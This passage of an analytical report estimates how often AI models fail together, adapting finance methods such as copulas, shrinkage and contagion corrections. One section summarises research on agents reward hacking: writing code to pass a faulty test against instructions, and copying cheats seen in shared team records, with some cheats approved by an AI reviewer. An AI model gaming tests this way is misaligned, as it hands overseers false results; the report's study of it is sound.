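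One average correlation is a crude summary of 2,211 pairs, so Chen also fitted a Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for each pair. It predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of MATH-500 problems, hardly closer to the observed 5.2% than the prediction from the average correlation. A Clayton copula predicted 2.6%. Separate correlations helped more on the programming problems, but the observed rate was still 1.7 times the prediction.

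No set of normally distributed scores could have had all 2,211 of the correlations estimated for the detailed fit at once. Chen replaced them with the nearest consistent set, which lowered the average ρ from 0.78 to 0.74 and so probably lowered the predicted joint failure rate too. This may explain part of the remaining gap.

Chen also drew random subsets of the 67 models. The copula was necessarily exact for pairs, because Chen had fitted it to them. Its error grew steadily with the size of the subset, reaching a factor of about 2.5 for the full set. Common shocks would produce this pattern, though the effect here is much milder than in the 3% example, where the factor is already 12 for ten models.

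### Why an earlier estimate was 32-fold

An earlier version of Chen's analysis found that the models failed together 32 times as often as predicted, instead of 2.5 times, because it used the wrong correlation in the copula. It used the correlation between two models' recorded failures, scored as 0 or 1, which averaged 0.53. It should have used ρ, the correlation between the hidden scores, which was 0.78. Statisticians call ρ the tetrachoric correlation, and Karl Pearson described how to estimate it in 1900.

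The correlation between recorded failures is lower than ρ because recording each result as 0 or 1 discards how narrowly the model succeeded or failed. The difference is especially large when failures are rare. If two models each fail on 5% of inputs and their recorded failures have a correlation of 0.4, the correct ρ is 0.74. An analyst who used 0.4 as ρ would predict that both fail on 0.94% of inputs, but the actual rate is 2.15%.

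This error becomes much larger in a big set of models. With 0.53 in place of 0.78, the copula predicted that all 67 models would fail on only 0.16% of the MATH-500 problems, and 5.2% is about 32 times that. On the programming problems, the same mistake raised the factor from 3.1 to 17. An analyst can catch the mistake by checking whether the copula reproduces the measured joint failure rate of each pair, as a properly fitted copula must.

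### Evidence in favour of the Gaussian copula

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found that a Gaussian copula described the failures of real models well. They asked 12 models 8,366 true-or-false medical questions made from the multiple-choice benchmark MedMCQA. They then fitted a ρ for each pair of models (0.55 on average), simulated failures from the copula, and counted how many models failed on each question. The simulated counts closely matched the real ones, including the small number of questions on which nine or more models failed.

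They also used the copula to derive an error floor, a failure rate that no way of combining the answers can beat, even with infinitely many models. In a very large set, the majority is wrong when each model has more than an even chance of failing. Under the copula, this happens when √ρ × U is below the failure threshold, so that

error floor = Φ(threshold / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other rule does better than the majority, assuming that all models are equally accurate and equally correlated, that true and false are equally common, and that the models err equally often on both.

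If models each fail on 5% of inputs and ρ is 0.74, voting can't reduce the failure rate below Φ(−1.91), or 2.8%. Voting barely helps when the models are very similar. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the average ρ was 0.90. At that value, voting among models that each fail on 6% of reviews can't reduce the failure rate below about 5.1%.

Chen cites this work as the closest to his own and reports the opposite conclusion about the copula. However, the error floor of a vote and the joint failure rate are different quantities. On an input that each model gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among many models is almost certain to be wrong, even though many of them are right. The same copula therefore implies that, as models are added, the vote's error rate stays above a positive floor while the joint failure rate shrinks to zero.

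In the common-shock example, the matching copula greatly underestimates how often every model fails, but it overestimates how often a large vote fails. It gives a failure rate of 4.1% for the vote, while the actual rate approaches 3.0%.

The studies disagree about how well the Gaussian copula fits, and the number of models in the set may explain much of the disagreement. Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models, and the gap Chen found was smaller for smaller sets. For Kohli's nine judges, the copula predicts that all are wrong on 5.0% of items and all are right on 28.3%, assuming that each judge has the average failure rate of 32.5% and each pair has the average error correlation of 0.391. Kohli observed 5.1% and 29.0%.

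So the Gaussian copula can be accurate for about ten models that fail fairly often on questions with a few fixed answers. This is weaker evidence for a hospital whose models fail on 1% of cases, because a few common shocks could cause most of those failures. One shared factor may also be too simple even for panels of judges. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) reports that every real panel its author tested failed a preliminary check for the one-factor model.

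### Can seventeen joint failures support the conclusion?

Chen's main result depends on 17 questions. The 95% interval for the joint failure rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but lies above both Gaussian predictions. When Chen also accounts for uncertainty in the correlations, the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures is 1.7 to 3.4. The programming result depends on only five problems, and its ratio could be from 1.5 to 6.2. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between observed and predicted failures, but the size of that gap is uncertain.

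The strength of the models raises a bigger doubt. Weak models in the pool can't explain the 5.2%, because adding a model can't raise the joint failure rate. But even the best model scored just 83.6% on Chen's 330 problems. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) tested several of the same models on its own sample of 500 problems from the same source, and GPT-5 Mini scored 94.8% and the much cheaper GPT-5 Nano 93.8%. Chen left out models sold specifically for long reasoning and limited the length of answers, so the tested models may have performed below their usual level.

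The models in a set can't all fail together more often than the best one fails. Gorbett and colleagues state this limit for pairs, a result that goes back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, but it holds for sets of any size. According to Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 99.4%, so it fails on about three of the 500 problems. Adding it to the pool with those settings would have cut the 17 joint failures to about three at most. The 5.2% is therefore specific to the models and conditions tested, and there may be very few of these problems on which all current models fail. Vals AI points out that the problems have been public for years, so some models may have seen the answers in training. It no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so high.

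Marking errors could also create the gap, because a wrong reference answer looks the same in the results as a common shock. The copula predicts only about seven joint failures among Chen's 330 questions, so marking errors on ten questions, or 3%, could explain the other ten. *ASyMOB* (2025) reports that existing mathematics benchmarks have up to 5% to 10% wrong labels and formatting errors. In one example, a stray comma turned the reference answer ½√x into two answers, "½, √x", so a program comparing answers would reject every correct solution.

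The marking program can also make mistakes. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists marking programs that reject correct answers because the word "Answer:" is missing, or because they read only the first or last boxed answer. Chen found such a problem in his own first marking program, whose scores were off by an average of five percentage points. He then marked everything again with a better one. GPT-5's score of 99.4% suggests that few reference answers in MATH-500 are wrong, but Chen's new program might still have rejected correct answers that other testers accept.

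This objection applies less to the programming results, because Chen kept only problems for which the marking program accepted a known correct solution. Chen also allowed three times the official time limit, since Python programs run slowly. All 18 models still failed on the same five of the 63 problems. But the 63 were difficult contest problems on which the average model succeeded only 45% of the time, so the 7.9% joint failure rate is weak evidence about routine work.

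Another benchmark shows how much faulty questions can add to the rate at which every model fails. In *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 10,198 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for finance exams. All 17 failed on 188 questions, or 1.8%. But 141 of those lacked information needed to answer them, such as a table that the original exam printed separately. Among the 7,625 complete questions, all 17 models failed on 47, or 0.6%. An audit of physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), counts an apparent error against a model only if the question is well posed, the reference answer is correct and the model's answer is wrong.

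Researchers can confirm some shared failures without reference answers. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

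A hospital that has run all its candidate models on the same cases can estimate their joint failure rate without a copula, by counting the cases on which every model failed. It can then ask a clinician to read those cases and remove any with a wrong reference answer or missing information. In Chen's main test, this would have meant reading 17 problems.

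## How much data the estimates need

A direct count of joint failures avoids the assumptions behind a copula, but it comes from a limited sample of cases. Even if the models and the workload never changed, the joint failure rate in the sample would differ from the true rate by chance. Investors face the same problem when they estimate returns and correlations, and this sampling error can make an optimised portfolio do worse than one that divides the money equally among its assets.

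### Why an optimiser favours wrong estimates

An optimiser is a program that uses estimated returns, variances and correlations to calculate the portfolio with the best predicted result. It can't distinguish a good asset from one that was lucky during the sample period, so it tends to put too much money into assets whose return is overestimated or whose risk is underestimated. *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (Michaud, 1989) called this the major problem with the method and warned that unconstrained optimisation can do worse than equal weights.

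*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an extreme example. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the money into it and −535% into the other. (A negative weight means borrowing an asset to sell it now and buy it back later.) This portfolio's true expected return is still 8%, but its standard deviation is 26%.

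Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that the danger was hype, because the weights swing most between assets that are close substitutes, where a wrong weight does little harm. Michaud (2019) wrote a reply. In the example, Kritzman is right if the investor can't use negative weights. All the money then goes into the first asset, which is almost as good as holding half of each. Buyers of AI models can't use negative weights either, since they can't send a vendor a negative share of their requests. If two models are nearly interchangeable, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Choosing a model that looked much better than it is can still do a lot of harm.

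### Equal shares against optimised shares

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 methods of optimising a portfolio with the rule of putting 1/N of the money into each of N assets. No method was consistently better than equal shares across the seven sets of monthly returns they used.

One measure of performance was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the riskless rate divided by its standard deviation. For sectors of the US stock market, Markowitz's method would have achieved a monthly ratio of 0.38 with hindsight. Using estimates from the preceding 120 months, it achieved 0.08, while investing in equal shares achieved 0.19.

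How much data would the optimiser need to catch up? If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, the proof by DeMiguel and colleagues gives

months needed = N / (S² − E²)

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E that of equal shares. With values typical of the US stock market, 0.15 and 0.12, a portfolio of 25 assets needs 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,100 months. Having to estimate the covariances as well adds only about 5%. For 50 assets the figure is more than 6,000 months, or 500 years. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison and, as their title says, found equal shares still hard to beat.

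Estimation error also explains why a plain average of forecasts often beats supposedly optimal weights, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) show. The formula for the best weight treats it as a fixed number, but an estimated weight varies from sample to sample. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the forecasts it combines, this variation adds

variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

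to the variance of the combined forecast's error.

The airline forecasts of Bates and Granger show how much error estimating a weight can add. The best weight would have lowered the mean squared error of 150 by only 0.11 compared with a plain average. If the monthly errors were independent and averaged zero, estimating the weight from n months of data would add roughly 150/n to the mean squared error of later forecasts. With twelve months of data, that is 12.5, over a hundred times the possible gain. The forecaster would need about 1,400 months of data for the gain to offset the added error.

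### Shrinkage

Investors can use what the data show about correlations without trusting every estimate. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2003), the method is to pull extreme estimates towards the average, because an unusually high or low estimate probably contains a large error. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix, the table of all variances and covariances, from past returns. Its entries are right on average but noisy.
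2. Build a second matrix, the target, with the same variances but with every correlation replaced by the average of all of them. The target is much less noisy, but it is wrong wherever pairs really differ.
3. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1, the shrinkage intensity.
4. Take δ × target + (1 − δ) × sample matrix.

Suppose the average correlation is 0.4 and one pair's estimated correlation is 0.1. With δ = 0.5 and equal variances, the shrunk estimate is 0.25.

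Ledoit and Wolf choose δ to minimise the expected squared distance between the result and the true matrix. For large samples this gives approximately

δ = (V − C) / D

V is the total sampling variance of the entries in the sample matrix, C is their total covariance with the entries of the target, and D is the squared distance between the target and the true matrix. δ rises with noise in the data and falls with real differences between pairs. The investor has to estimate V, C and D from the same returns, and sets δ to 0 if the result is negative or to 1 if it is above 1.

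Ledoit and Wolf tested shrinkage on US stocks from 1983 to 2002, using the previous 60 months of returns for each estimate and a simulated manager with some skill at forecasting. They measured the information ratio, which is the average return above a market index divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Shrinkage raised the ratio at all five portfolio sizes they tried, including from 0.97 to 1.24 for 30 stocks and from 0.20 to 0.30 for 500 stocks.

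The same calculation could make estimates of the error correlations between models more stable. But Ledoit and Wolf warn against using a single average correlation when the assets are of different kinds, such as stocks and bonds. A hospital should therefore not shrink the correlation between a clinician and a model towards the average correlation between models, because the clinician and the model may fail on different cases.

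### Thousands of pairs and few failures

Chen's 67 models form 67 × 66/2 = 2,211 pairs. Suppose every pair had the same true joint failure rate of 0.8%, and a buyer tested all the models on 1,000 cases. A typical pair would fail together about eight times, but on average six or seven pairs would fail together at most once by luck. A buyer who chose the pair with the fewest joint failures would probably estimate its rate at 0.1% or zero instead of 0.8%.

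This is Michaud's problem without portfolio weights. A shorter list of models reduces it. Five models form only ten pairs, and the chance that any of those pairs would show so few joint failures is at most 3%. The buyer can also retest the chosen pair on new cases, which removes the bias from picking the best of many results.

In finance, errors in expected returns harm a portfolio more than errors in covariances do. For a failover pair, however, the joint failure rate is harder to estimate than either model's own failure rate, because joint failures are rarer. If two models each fail on 5% of inputs with a correlation of 0.1, a test of 1,000 cases should produce about 50 failures per model but only about seven joint failures. Sampling error would typically be about 14% of the true rate for a single model and 37% for the pair.

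Estimates of the correlation between two models' failures are very unstable when the models rarely fail. If each model fails on ten of 1,000 cases, two joint failures give a correlation of 0.19, and each additional joint failure raises it by 0.10. Kohli's judges failed on about a third of their 1,000 items, so their correlations were accurate to within about 0.06. A hospital testing models that rarely fail would need far more cases for the same accuracy.

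### When a test finds no joint failures

Suppose two models never fail together in n independent cases drawn from the workload. If the true joint failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the joint failure rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n. A clean test of 300 cases still allows a rate of 1%.

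| Rate the buyer wants to rule out | Cases needed with no joint failures | Cases needed with one joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Two models that each fail on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, would fail together on one input in 10,000. Showing that a pair's joint failure rate is this low takes about 30,000 cases without a joint failure. Even a pair whose true rate is half that, one in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of passing this test.

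Measuring each model's failure rate and seeing no joint failures in a modest test is not enough to assume that the models fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives an example in which versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the failure rate of a three-version system at about three per 100 million hours, over 300 times too low.

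This mistake is just as easy to make with models. If two models each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, they fail together about eleven times as often as independent models would. Yet a test of 500 inputs has a 58% chance of finding no joint failures.

The cases must also be independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that questions about the same passage of text tend to be easy or hard together, so intervals that ignore this are too narrow. Ten questions about each of 100 patients likewise give less information than one question about each of 1,000 patients.

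### Comparing two candidate pairs

Suppose a hospital tests three models on the same 1,000 cases. Models A and B fail together on six cases, and A and C on nine. B looks like the better backup for A, with a joint failure rate of 0.6% compared with 0.9% for C.

A Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with such a count. For six joint failures, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which a test would produce six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would produce six or more only 2.5% of the time. The results are

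- 0.22% to 1.30% for six joint failures
- 0.41% to 1.70% for nine.

Each interval contains the other pair's measured rate, so the hospital can't tell the pairs apart on these intervals.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and prefer either the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower, or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson intervals here are 0.28% to 1.30% and 0.47% to 1.70%, which overlap almost as much as the Clopper–Pearson intervals. The more familiar method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, is risky for rare failures. If a test finds no joint failures, this method gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though the test hasn't shown that joint failures never happen.

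A paired test can detect smaller differences because both pairs faced the same cases. It counts only the cases on which one pair failed and the other did not, and checks whether those failures fall mostly on one side. If all six of the A–B failures are also among the nine A–C failures, three cases remain, and A–C is the pair that failed in each. Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided a quarter of the time, so even the most favourable overlap leaves the result inconclusive.

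With that overlap and the same underlying rates, the hospital would need about 2,600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the two pairs never failed on the same case, it would need about 13,000, the same as if it tested each pair on a separate set of cases. Some overlap is likely because model A belongs to both pairs.

### Correlation matrices that cannot exist

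Estimated correlations can be inconsistent with each other even if each one lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an analyst estimates a correlation of 0.9 between models A and B, 0.9 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. These can't all be right, because if A and C are both that strongly correlated with B, they must also be correlated with each other.

A portfolio could hold three assets with these correlations, each with a variance of 1, in weights of 1, −1 and 1. The three variances add up to 3, and the correlations contribute 2 × (−0.9 − 0.9 + 0) = −3.6. The portfolio formula therefore gives a variance of −0.6, which is a contradiction because variance cannot be negative. An optimiser that allows negative weights would treat this as very low risk and make the position as large as its constraints permit.

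Analysts detect the problem by calculating the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances of certain weighted combinations of the assets. A valid correlation matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix in the example has one, about −0.27, and the matrix Chen estimated for 67 models had 26.

Ordinary correlations calculated from one complete table of successes and failures always form a valid correlation matrix. If the table has gaps, the matrix can be invalid because different pairs may use different cases. Chen used only questions that every model had attempted, but estimated the correlation between hidden scores separately for each pair, so the 2,211 estimates may not form a valid matrix. This can happen because of sampling error, or because the models' real failures don't follow a Gaussian copula.

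The usual repair is to replace the matrix with the nearest valid one, meaning the one that minimizes the sum of squared changes to its entries. In the three-model example, this lowers the two correlations of 0.9 to 0.74 and raises the correlation of zero to 0.11, so the pair that looked uncorrelated now appears correlated even though no new data were collected.

This repair lowered Chen's average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74. For two models that each fail on 5% of inputs, that drop lowers the predicted joint failure rate from about 2.4% to 2.15%. The repaired matrix is mathematically consistent but no longer matches what the analyst measured for each pair. Shrinkage can also make a matrix valid. Averaging each correlation in the example with their mean of 0.6 gives 0.75, 0.75 and 0.3, which three assets can have.

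A buyer choosing a failover pair can avoid this problem by comparing counts of joint failures. The buyer needs the matrix only to run an optimiser or simulate a larger set of models.

### Buying more data

An investor who needs 3,000 months of returns has to wait 250 years, but a buyer of AI models can test them all on the same inputs whenever needed. Each additional model requires only one more run through the cases, and the buyer can then compare it with every model already tested. For example, 67 runs were enough to compare all 2,211 of Chen's pairs.

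Model calls can be cheap. Chen spent about $560 on all the study's experiments, including abandoned ones. But a program could mark the answers to most of those tests, whereas a hospital needs clinicians to decide the right answers. It can't save their time by labelling only the cases where two models disagree, because that would miss every case where both give the same wrong answer.

Expert labels can cost far more than the tests. Bowyer and colleagues cite a collection of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. That is about $3,900 per contract, so 30,000 cases at the same price would cost nearly $120 million. Many medical or banking decisions are cheaper to label than a long contract, but many buyers still won't be able to afford enough labels to check a target of one joint failure in 10,000.

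A buyer doesn't need experts to label outages, but can't make a vendor's data centre fail for a test. Estimates of joint outages therefore depend on past events, as an investor's estimates do.

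## Why past correlations may not hold

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they help only if the future resembles the past. Statisticians call this condition stationarity, meaning that the statistics of a process stay the same over time. Markowitz assumed stationarity for simplicity. If it fails, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a rate that no longer applies.

Two models' joint failure rate stays the same if the hospital's mix of inputs and the models' responses to each input don't change, but neither condition is safe to assume for long.

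### The same questions without answer options

Changing only the form of answer a workload requires can make models fail together. Chen took 79 graduate-level science questions that models had answered as multiple choice and asked them again without the options. When the options were given, practically no question was missed by every model. Without them, all the models missed the same 10 questions, or 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

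Lucky guesses could explain much of the difference. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random when it can't answer a question. It is right a quarter of the time, so a failure rate of 34% with options means that it can't answer about 45% of the questions. That is close to the 49% failure rate that Chen measured without options. Guessing also makes joint failures look rarer. On a question that no model can answer, two models guessing at random are both wrong 56% of the time, three are all wrong 42% of the time and ten only 6%. The effect is smaller for real models, because they tend to pick the same wrong option. Still, a hospital that tests three models with multiple-choice questions and then uses them to write free-text notes could miss half of the joint failures.

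The 12.7% figure may be too high. Five language models marked the free-text answers, and a marking mistake they shared would look like a joint failure. A question that makes little sense without its answer options would also look like one. There were only ten joint failures, so a few such cases would noticeably inflate the figure.

Error correlations also depend on the subject and difficulty of the questions. The same 15 models had an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mix of four standard benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one, although all 15 failed together on about 3% of questions in both. Attackers can also change the workload by searching for inputs that defeat many models at once.

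### Model versions that change or disappear

Buyers request a model by name, but the vendor can change which model the name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases in nineteen months. By the end of that period, a correlation measured in the first month would have described a model that customers no longer received. All nine vendors in the study also offer names for particular versions, often dated, but only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently refers to.

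A fixed model version can also change if the provider alters its software, hardware or hidden instructions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first pieces of its reply. They compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged unusually large shifts.

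Tracking of model endpoints turned up 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, a buyer with two models would have an 82% chance of at least one change within a year. But 34 of the 37 changes affected models whose weights are public, and 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. By the 3/n rule, OpenAI's rate was probably below about 0.43 per endpoint per year. The method also can't show whether a change made any answers worse.

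One of the OpenAI versions that looked stable in 2025 may have changed later. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect. Eight identical runs in June each showed an effect of exactly zero. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the software that ran the experiment could also produce eight exact zeros, so this is weak evidence.

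*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more worrying case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a general model name that OpenAI can reassign to newer versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Vendors also withdraw model versions. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, fourteen months after the date in the model's name. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and requests to the model fail after that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of Kohli's nine judges, so nobody can now repeat that experiment in full through Anthropic's own service.

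OpenAI plans to shut down its August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks which model the general name "gpt-5-mini" will refer to once the dated version is gone. New models arrive faster than old ones are retired. The endoflife.date page *OpenAI API models* lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November.

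An update can make a model more accurate but make a failover pair that includes it less reliable. Suppose models A and B each fail on 5% of inputs, and both fail on 0.73%. An update to A fixes 3 percentage points of its failures, all on inputs that B handles correctly, and adds 2 points of new failures, all on inputs where B fails. A now fails on 4% of inputs, but both models fail on 2.73%, nearly four times as many as before. A vendor that reports only A's accuracy would describe this update as an improvement.

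### Are models becoming more alike?

Successive versions might also fail together more often, for example because vendors train them on text generated by rival models. More accurate models tend to share more mistakes, and Kim and colleagues infer from this that newer models may be converging. But their evidence compares strong and weak models at one date, so it can't show whether the best models of 2026 fail together more often than the best models of 2024 did.

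To learn whether correlations between models hold over time, researchers would have to test each generation of models on the same questions. Economists have such a series for stock markets. *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 1999) cites a study in which the average correlation between the American market and those of other rich countries rose by about 0.36 between 1960 and 1990. For language models, researchers would have to save each version's answers before the vendor retires it.

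Even if models are converging, joint failures need not become more common. Suppose two models' failure rates each fall from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their failures doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The joint failure rate then falls from 3.7% to 3.1%, so the system is safer. But the second model helps less than before, because the pair now fails only 1.6 times less often than a single model, down from 2.7 times.

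### Agents that copy each other

Everything so far assumes that one model's failure doesn't cause another's. Agents that share files or messages can break this assumption without any update. (Vendors' outages can also be linked this way, when users move to a rival.)

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% broke this rule. Vaid then let agents running the same model read a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

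The effect extended beyond copies of one model. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Suppose a company uses these two models together, 10% of its shared records contain an accepted cheat, and the models decide independently for any given record. With clean records, both would cheat on 1.5% of tasks. With the company's actual records, both would cheat on 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 49.9%, or about 6.4%. The record acts as a common shock that raises the correlation from zero to 0.19, which separate tests of the two models would not detect.

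A shared instruction can have the same effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not told this, 4 cheated.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

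Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. This suggests that the choice of model matters, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the figures don't show how often models copy cheats in real deployments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case where nobody set out to study cheating. The agents were all copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and shared a library of accepted work. This single case study doesn't establish how much of the cheating came from copying.

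### Correlations in financial crises

Investors similarly worry that assets become more correlated during a crisis, when diversification is most needed. Early studies of the 1987 stock market crash found such a rise, but some of it was an artefact of how they measured correlation.

Measured correlation can change even when the true correlation does not. *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets* (Longin and Solnik, 2000) illustrates this with simulated American and British returns whose true correlation is always 0.50. It splits the data in half by the size of the American return, regardless of direction. The correlation is 0.21 in the half with small returns and 0.62 in the half with large ones. American returns hardly vary in the first half, so most of the movement in British returns has other causes. The large American returns in the second half make the same link between the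 markets easier to see.

Forbes and Rigobon derived a correction. Suppose one market's return is a fixed multiple of another's plus independent noise, and their correlation in normal times is r. If the variance of the first market's returns rises by a factor of 1 + δ, the measured correlation becomes

measured correlation = r × √((1 + δ) / (1 + δr²))

With r = 0.4 and a tenfold rise in variance, the measured correlation is 0.81, even though the link between the markets hasn't changed. Forbes and Rigobon solved this formula for r to correct the correlations measured during the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. Correlations with Hong Kong had risen significantly in 15 of 27 other markets before the correction, but only in Italy after it.

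The title *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* overstates this result. The average corrected correlation still rose from 0.22 to 0.32. The crisis period covered only one month, so the corrected correlations had standard errors between 0.16 and 0.33, and the test could easily have missed real increases. The correction also assumes that no common shock hit both markets. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia used a more general test and found contagion in 5 of 17 countries. Rigobon later concluded in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* that no single technique solves the whole measurement problem.

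Other evidence suggests that part of the rise in correlation is real. An artefact of volatility alone would affect gains and losses equally. But Longin and Solnik studied extreme monthly returns in the five largest stock markets from 1958 to 1996 and found that large losses were more correlated than a normal distribution implies, while large gains were not. Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, found the same asymmetry within the American market. When a group of stocks and the market fell together, their correlation was on average 11.6% higher than a normal distribution implies.

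### When a workload gets harder

The correlation between two models' failures can also change even if the models don't. In the earlier example, each model fails on 1% of easy inputs and 41% of hard ones, and the two fail independently on any given input. Only the share of hard inputs changes in the table, as it might during an epidemic with unusual symptoms.

| Share of hard inputs | One model fails | Both fail | Correlation r |
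|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 9% | 3.4% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 21% | 8.4% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 41% | 16.8% | 0 |

As the workload gets harder, joint failures become ten times as common while the correlation between the two models' failures falls to zero. The correlation measures how much knowing whether one model failed helps predict whether the other did, and it doesn't help when every input is equally hard. A hospital that monitored only the correlation would think its pair of models had improved.

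The joint failure rate stays at 0.01% for easy inputs and 16.8% for hard ones. A hospital that records these two rates separately can calculate the overall joint failure rate for any mix of easy and hard inputs, as long as the models don't change and future hard inputs resemble the ones it tested.

### Which remedies from finance work for models?

Investors often estimate correlations from a rolling window of recent returns, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive. A short window reflects changes quickly but gives noisy estimates, while a long one includes data from conditions that no longer hold.

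Buyers of AI models can largely avoid this compromise, because they can run a new model on every case they have labelled. Suppose a hospital's clinicians label 100 cases a month and each model version lasts fourteen months. If the hospital collected a new set of cases for each version, it would have at most 1,400, and a test that found no joint failures could only rule out a joint failure rate above about 0.2%. If it kept its cases instead, it would have 6,000 after five years and could rule out a rate above 0.05%. Some old cases will no longer match current practice, and the hospital should drop those.

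*RADE* (2026) accordingly recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set from changed conditions. It also suggests measuring how often the new version's outcome differs from the old one's on the same request. If an update changes whether the model succeeds or fails on 1% of inputs, the joint failure rate of any pair containing that model can change by at most one percentage point. The hospital should also run the old version twice, because some differences are only randomness. In one 2023 comparison, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, respectively.

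*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until it passes. These checks work when the hospital chooses to adopt a new version, but not when a model changes but keeps its name. The hospital can only try to detect such changes. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly test would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating 100 benchmark questions every hour. The hospital could use this test to decide when to rerun its full set of cases. But only 23% of the endpoints they reached through the gateway OpenRouter returned the probabilities the test needs.

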